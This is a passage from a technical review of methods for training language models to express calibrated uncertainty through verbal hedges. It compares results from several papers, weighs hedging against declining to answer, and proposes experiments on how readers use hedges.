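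On new TriviaQA questions and on unambiguous questions from another set, AmbigQA, accuracy rose in step with the stated hedge. This held for both sizes of model, with and without prior training as an assistant. Chaudhry and colleagues summarise the match with *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

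ECE = Σ (share of answers in group × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|)

The researchers converted each hedge into a stated confidence using the same table they had used to choose it. The test therefore shows that the model learned the table's meanings, and readers who interpret the hedges differently would find them less well calibrated.

Chaudhry and colleagues got the lowest calibration error by appending the hedge after the answer, rather than putting it before the answer or blending it into the sentence. They suggest that a hedge at the end can't influence which answer the model gives. In FUT, however, blended hedges did better than appended ones on every model. One likely reason is that the two papers scored hedges differently. Chaudhry and colleagues separated the hedge from the answer and used a table to convert it to a number, while FUT used GPT-5 to judge replies, and it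 may have misread the appended hedges. Rescoring FUT's appended hedges with a table would be an easy way to test this.

*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step procedure that starts from agreement, as FUT does, and then corrects it with an answer key.

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and count how often each distinct answer appears.
2. Fit an isotonic regression from these frequencies to correctness.
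3. Sort the corrected values into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and append the matching label to the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the labelled answers, with at most one wrong answer per question.

The tests used two multiple-choice sets, MMLU (academic subjects) and SocialIQA (everyday social situations). The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparison methods are a prompt that asks the untuned model for its confidence and the clustering method of Farquhar and colleagues, which needs 20 samples for every question a user asks.

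| Model and questions | Prompt only | Clustering of 20 samples | Uncertainty Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 |

The tuned models did best in every row while generating only one answer, but they were 1 to 8 percentage points less accurate than with the prompt. Of the answers they marked as high or very high confidence, 76% to 83% were right. Hager and colleagues don't report a calibration error because their five labels have no agreed numerical values. The results therefore show that the labels sort right answers from wrong ones, which helps a reader decide which answers to check.

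One of their experiments bears directly on FUT. They trained Llama on SocialIQA again without the correction in step 2, so that the labels came straight from the frequencies. The AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.680. Uncorrected agreement was therefore still much more informative about correctness than the model's prompted confidence, at 0.545, but the answer key added a good deal. (Even this version wasn't free of answer keys, since the limit on wrong answers still depended on one.)

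The size of the drop probably comes from sorting the frequencies into five ranges, since the regression never reverses the order of two frequencies and AUROC depends only on order. If an overconfident model gives most of its answers more than 80% of the time, nearly all of them get the label "very high confidence", and the labels no longer distinguish them. The correction spreads them over several labels. FUT's nine ranges, four of them above 0.55, would hide fewer of these differences, but answers that a model always repeats would still share the label "certain".

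The correction made no real difference for models that were already well calibrated. A small T5 model tuned to follow instructions scored 0.751 with and without it, and another, tuned on questions about short passages, scored 0.804 with it and 0.800 without. On FLAN-T5, which had seen the calibration questions during earlier training, the correction slightly lowered the score, from 0.883 to 0.873. This fits the findings on semantic calibration. An answer key is useful for models whose agreement no longer matches their accuracy, provided that the questions are new to the model.

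Two earlier methods also start from disagreement between samples, and aim to make hedges reflect correctness. SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024) samples chains of reasoning from a model, uses another language model to summarise where they disagree, and trains the first model on those summaries to express calibrated uncertainty. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to longer texts with many claims, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to make the hedges match how often the claims are right.

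### Hedging or declining to answer

The main argument for accepting agreement as a target comes from the 2026 position paper by Yona and colleagues, who think models may never be able to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones. In the studies they review, AUROC for realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues, in their work on semantic entropy, report an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

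A model that must avoid errors therefore has to withhold many correct answers, a loss they call the "utility tax". They simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct answers. The loss would still be about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and would drop below 5% only with an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher. These percentages also depend on the simulated spread of confidence, so other models with the same AUROC could lose more or fewer correct answers.

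Yona and colleagues propose that models instead give uncertain answers with suitable hedges. They consider this feasible because the hedges only have to match the model's own probabilities.

Hedging preserves the correct answers, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to distinguish them from wrong ones. A reader who relies only on the hedges and can tolerate only 5% errors must ignore the same 52% of correct answers that a cautious model would have withheld. However, hedging lets each reader choose the threshold. Someone settling a casual argument can accept "likely", while someone checking a drug dose can look up everything below "certain". This is an advantage over a single threshold for everyone, as long as confident answers are usually right.

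Yona and colleagues answer several objections. One is that models may already contain the information needed to separate truth from error, and that better methods could extract it. They reply that searching for such methods is worthwhile but assumes that models have a general representation of truth covering even the most obscure facts. Existing methods for detecting truth from a model's internal activations transfer poorly to new data, whereas usable signals of confidence are available now. Another objection is that focusing on hedging could divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They consider the two goals complementary and note that developers have strong reasons to improve models' knowledge anyway.

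More recent evidence suggests that the price of avoiding errors varies a good deal. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models to decline mathematics problems they were likely to get wrong. A correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth a value *c* between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer is worth 0. Training directly on the average reward could collapse into always declining, because the training signal fades once a model almost always does the same thing. They instead maximise

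(1 − *c*) log P(correct) + *c* log P(not wrong)

The first term falls without limit as correct answers become rare, so a model that always declines still has a strong incentive to attempt problems.

On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of attempts to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of attempts were correct to begin with, so that drop is a loss of at least about 15% of the correct answers. At least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong. The trade-off is much better than the simulation suggests at first glance, but it is far from eliminating errors.

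The result may not carry over to questions like those in PopQA. While working on a mathematics problem, a model can detect that its approach has failed or that two results conflict, but it has no comparable way to check whether it has recalled a film's director correctly. The training also depended on knowing which answers were correct. The experiment therefore challenges the idea that declining to answer must always involve a large tradeoff, but it doesn't show that the tradeoff would be small for obscure facts.

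Yona and colleagues also list unsolved problems, some of which apply directly to FUT. FUT fixes its hedges when the training data are made, but the right hedge changes whenever later training makes the model more or less consistent. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without detecting anything about its own distribution of answers. FUT's scores on held-out questions can't rule this out, because obscure names and inconsistent answers tend to occur together. Comparing equally obscure questions that the model answers with different degrees of consistency would help test for such a shortcut.

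A harder problem is deciding which model the hedges should be faithful to. If preference training makes a model repeat answers that its base version gave only half the time, FUT applied to the finished model will label them "certain". Hedges based on the base model's samples would be a worse guide to what the finished model will answer next time but, given Nakkiran and colleagues' results, probably a better guide to whether the answer is true. The right hedge for a sentence then depends on whether the aim is faithfulness or correctness. Applying FUT before preference training, as in the original experiments, only postpones the choice, since the later training could change both the answers and the hedges.

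### What hedges do for readers

Zhou and colleagues' trivia game showed that people respond to hedges. Eikema and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Steyvers and colleagues (2025) to support the view that hedges help people judge how much to trust an answer. But the trivia game measured only how players reacted to the wording, and a person who follows a hedge benefits only if hedged answers are wrong more often than the others.

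The published tests of FUT don't measure whether its hedges lead to better decisions. Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 in place of readers, and the human raters in Liu and colleagues' rerun compared how natural and helpful the wording seemed. Helpfulness ratings are a poor measure of decision quality because people may prefer replies that sound sure. Yona and colleagues discuss this preference as an objection to their own proposal. They answer that hedging is meant for factual questions, not creative work, and that in a long reply it can be confined to a single date or line of code. On PopQA, though, a faithful model has to express doubt about most of its answers, so it can do little to limit its hedging.

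A direct test would show people the same answers with FUT's hedges, with hedges corrected using an answer key, with FUT's hedges shuffled at random, and with no hedges. Participants would accept each answer or look it up, and the researchers would count the wrong answers they accepted and the correct answers they checked unnecessarily. Comparing FUT's hedges with the shuffled ones would show whether agreement helps at all, and comparing them with the corrected ones would show how much worse readers do without an answer key. The questions should include common misconceptions, where a model trained on agreement would express the most certainty in its mistakes.
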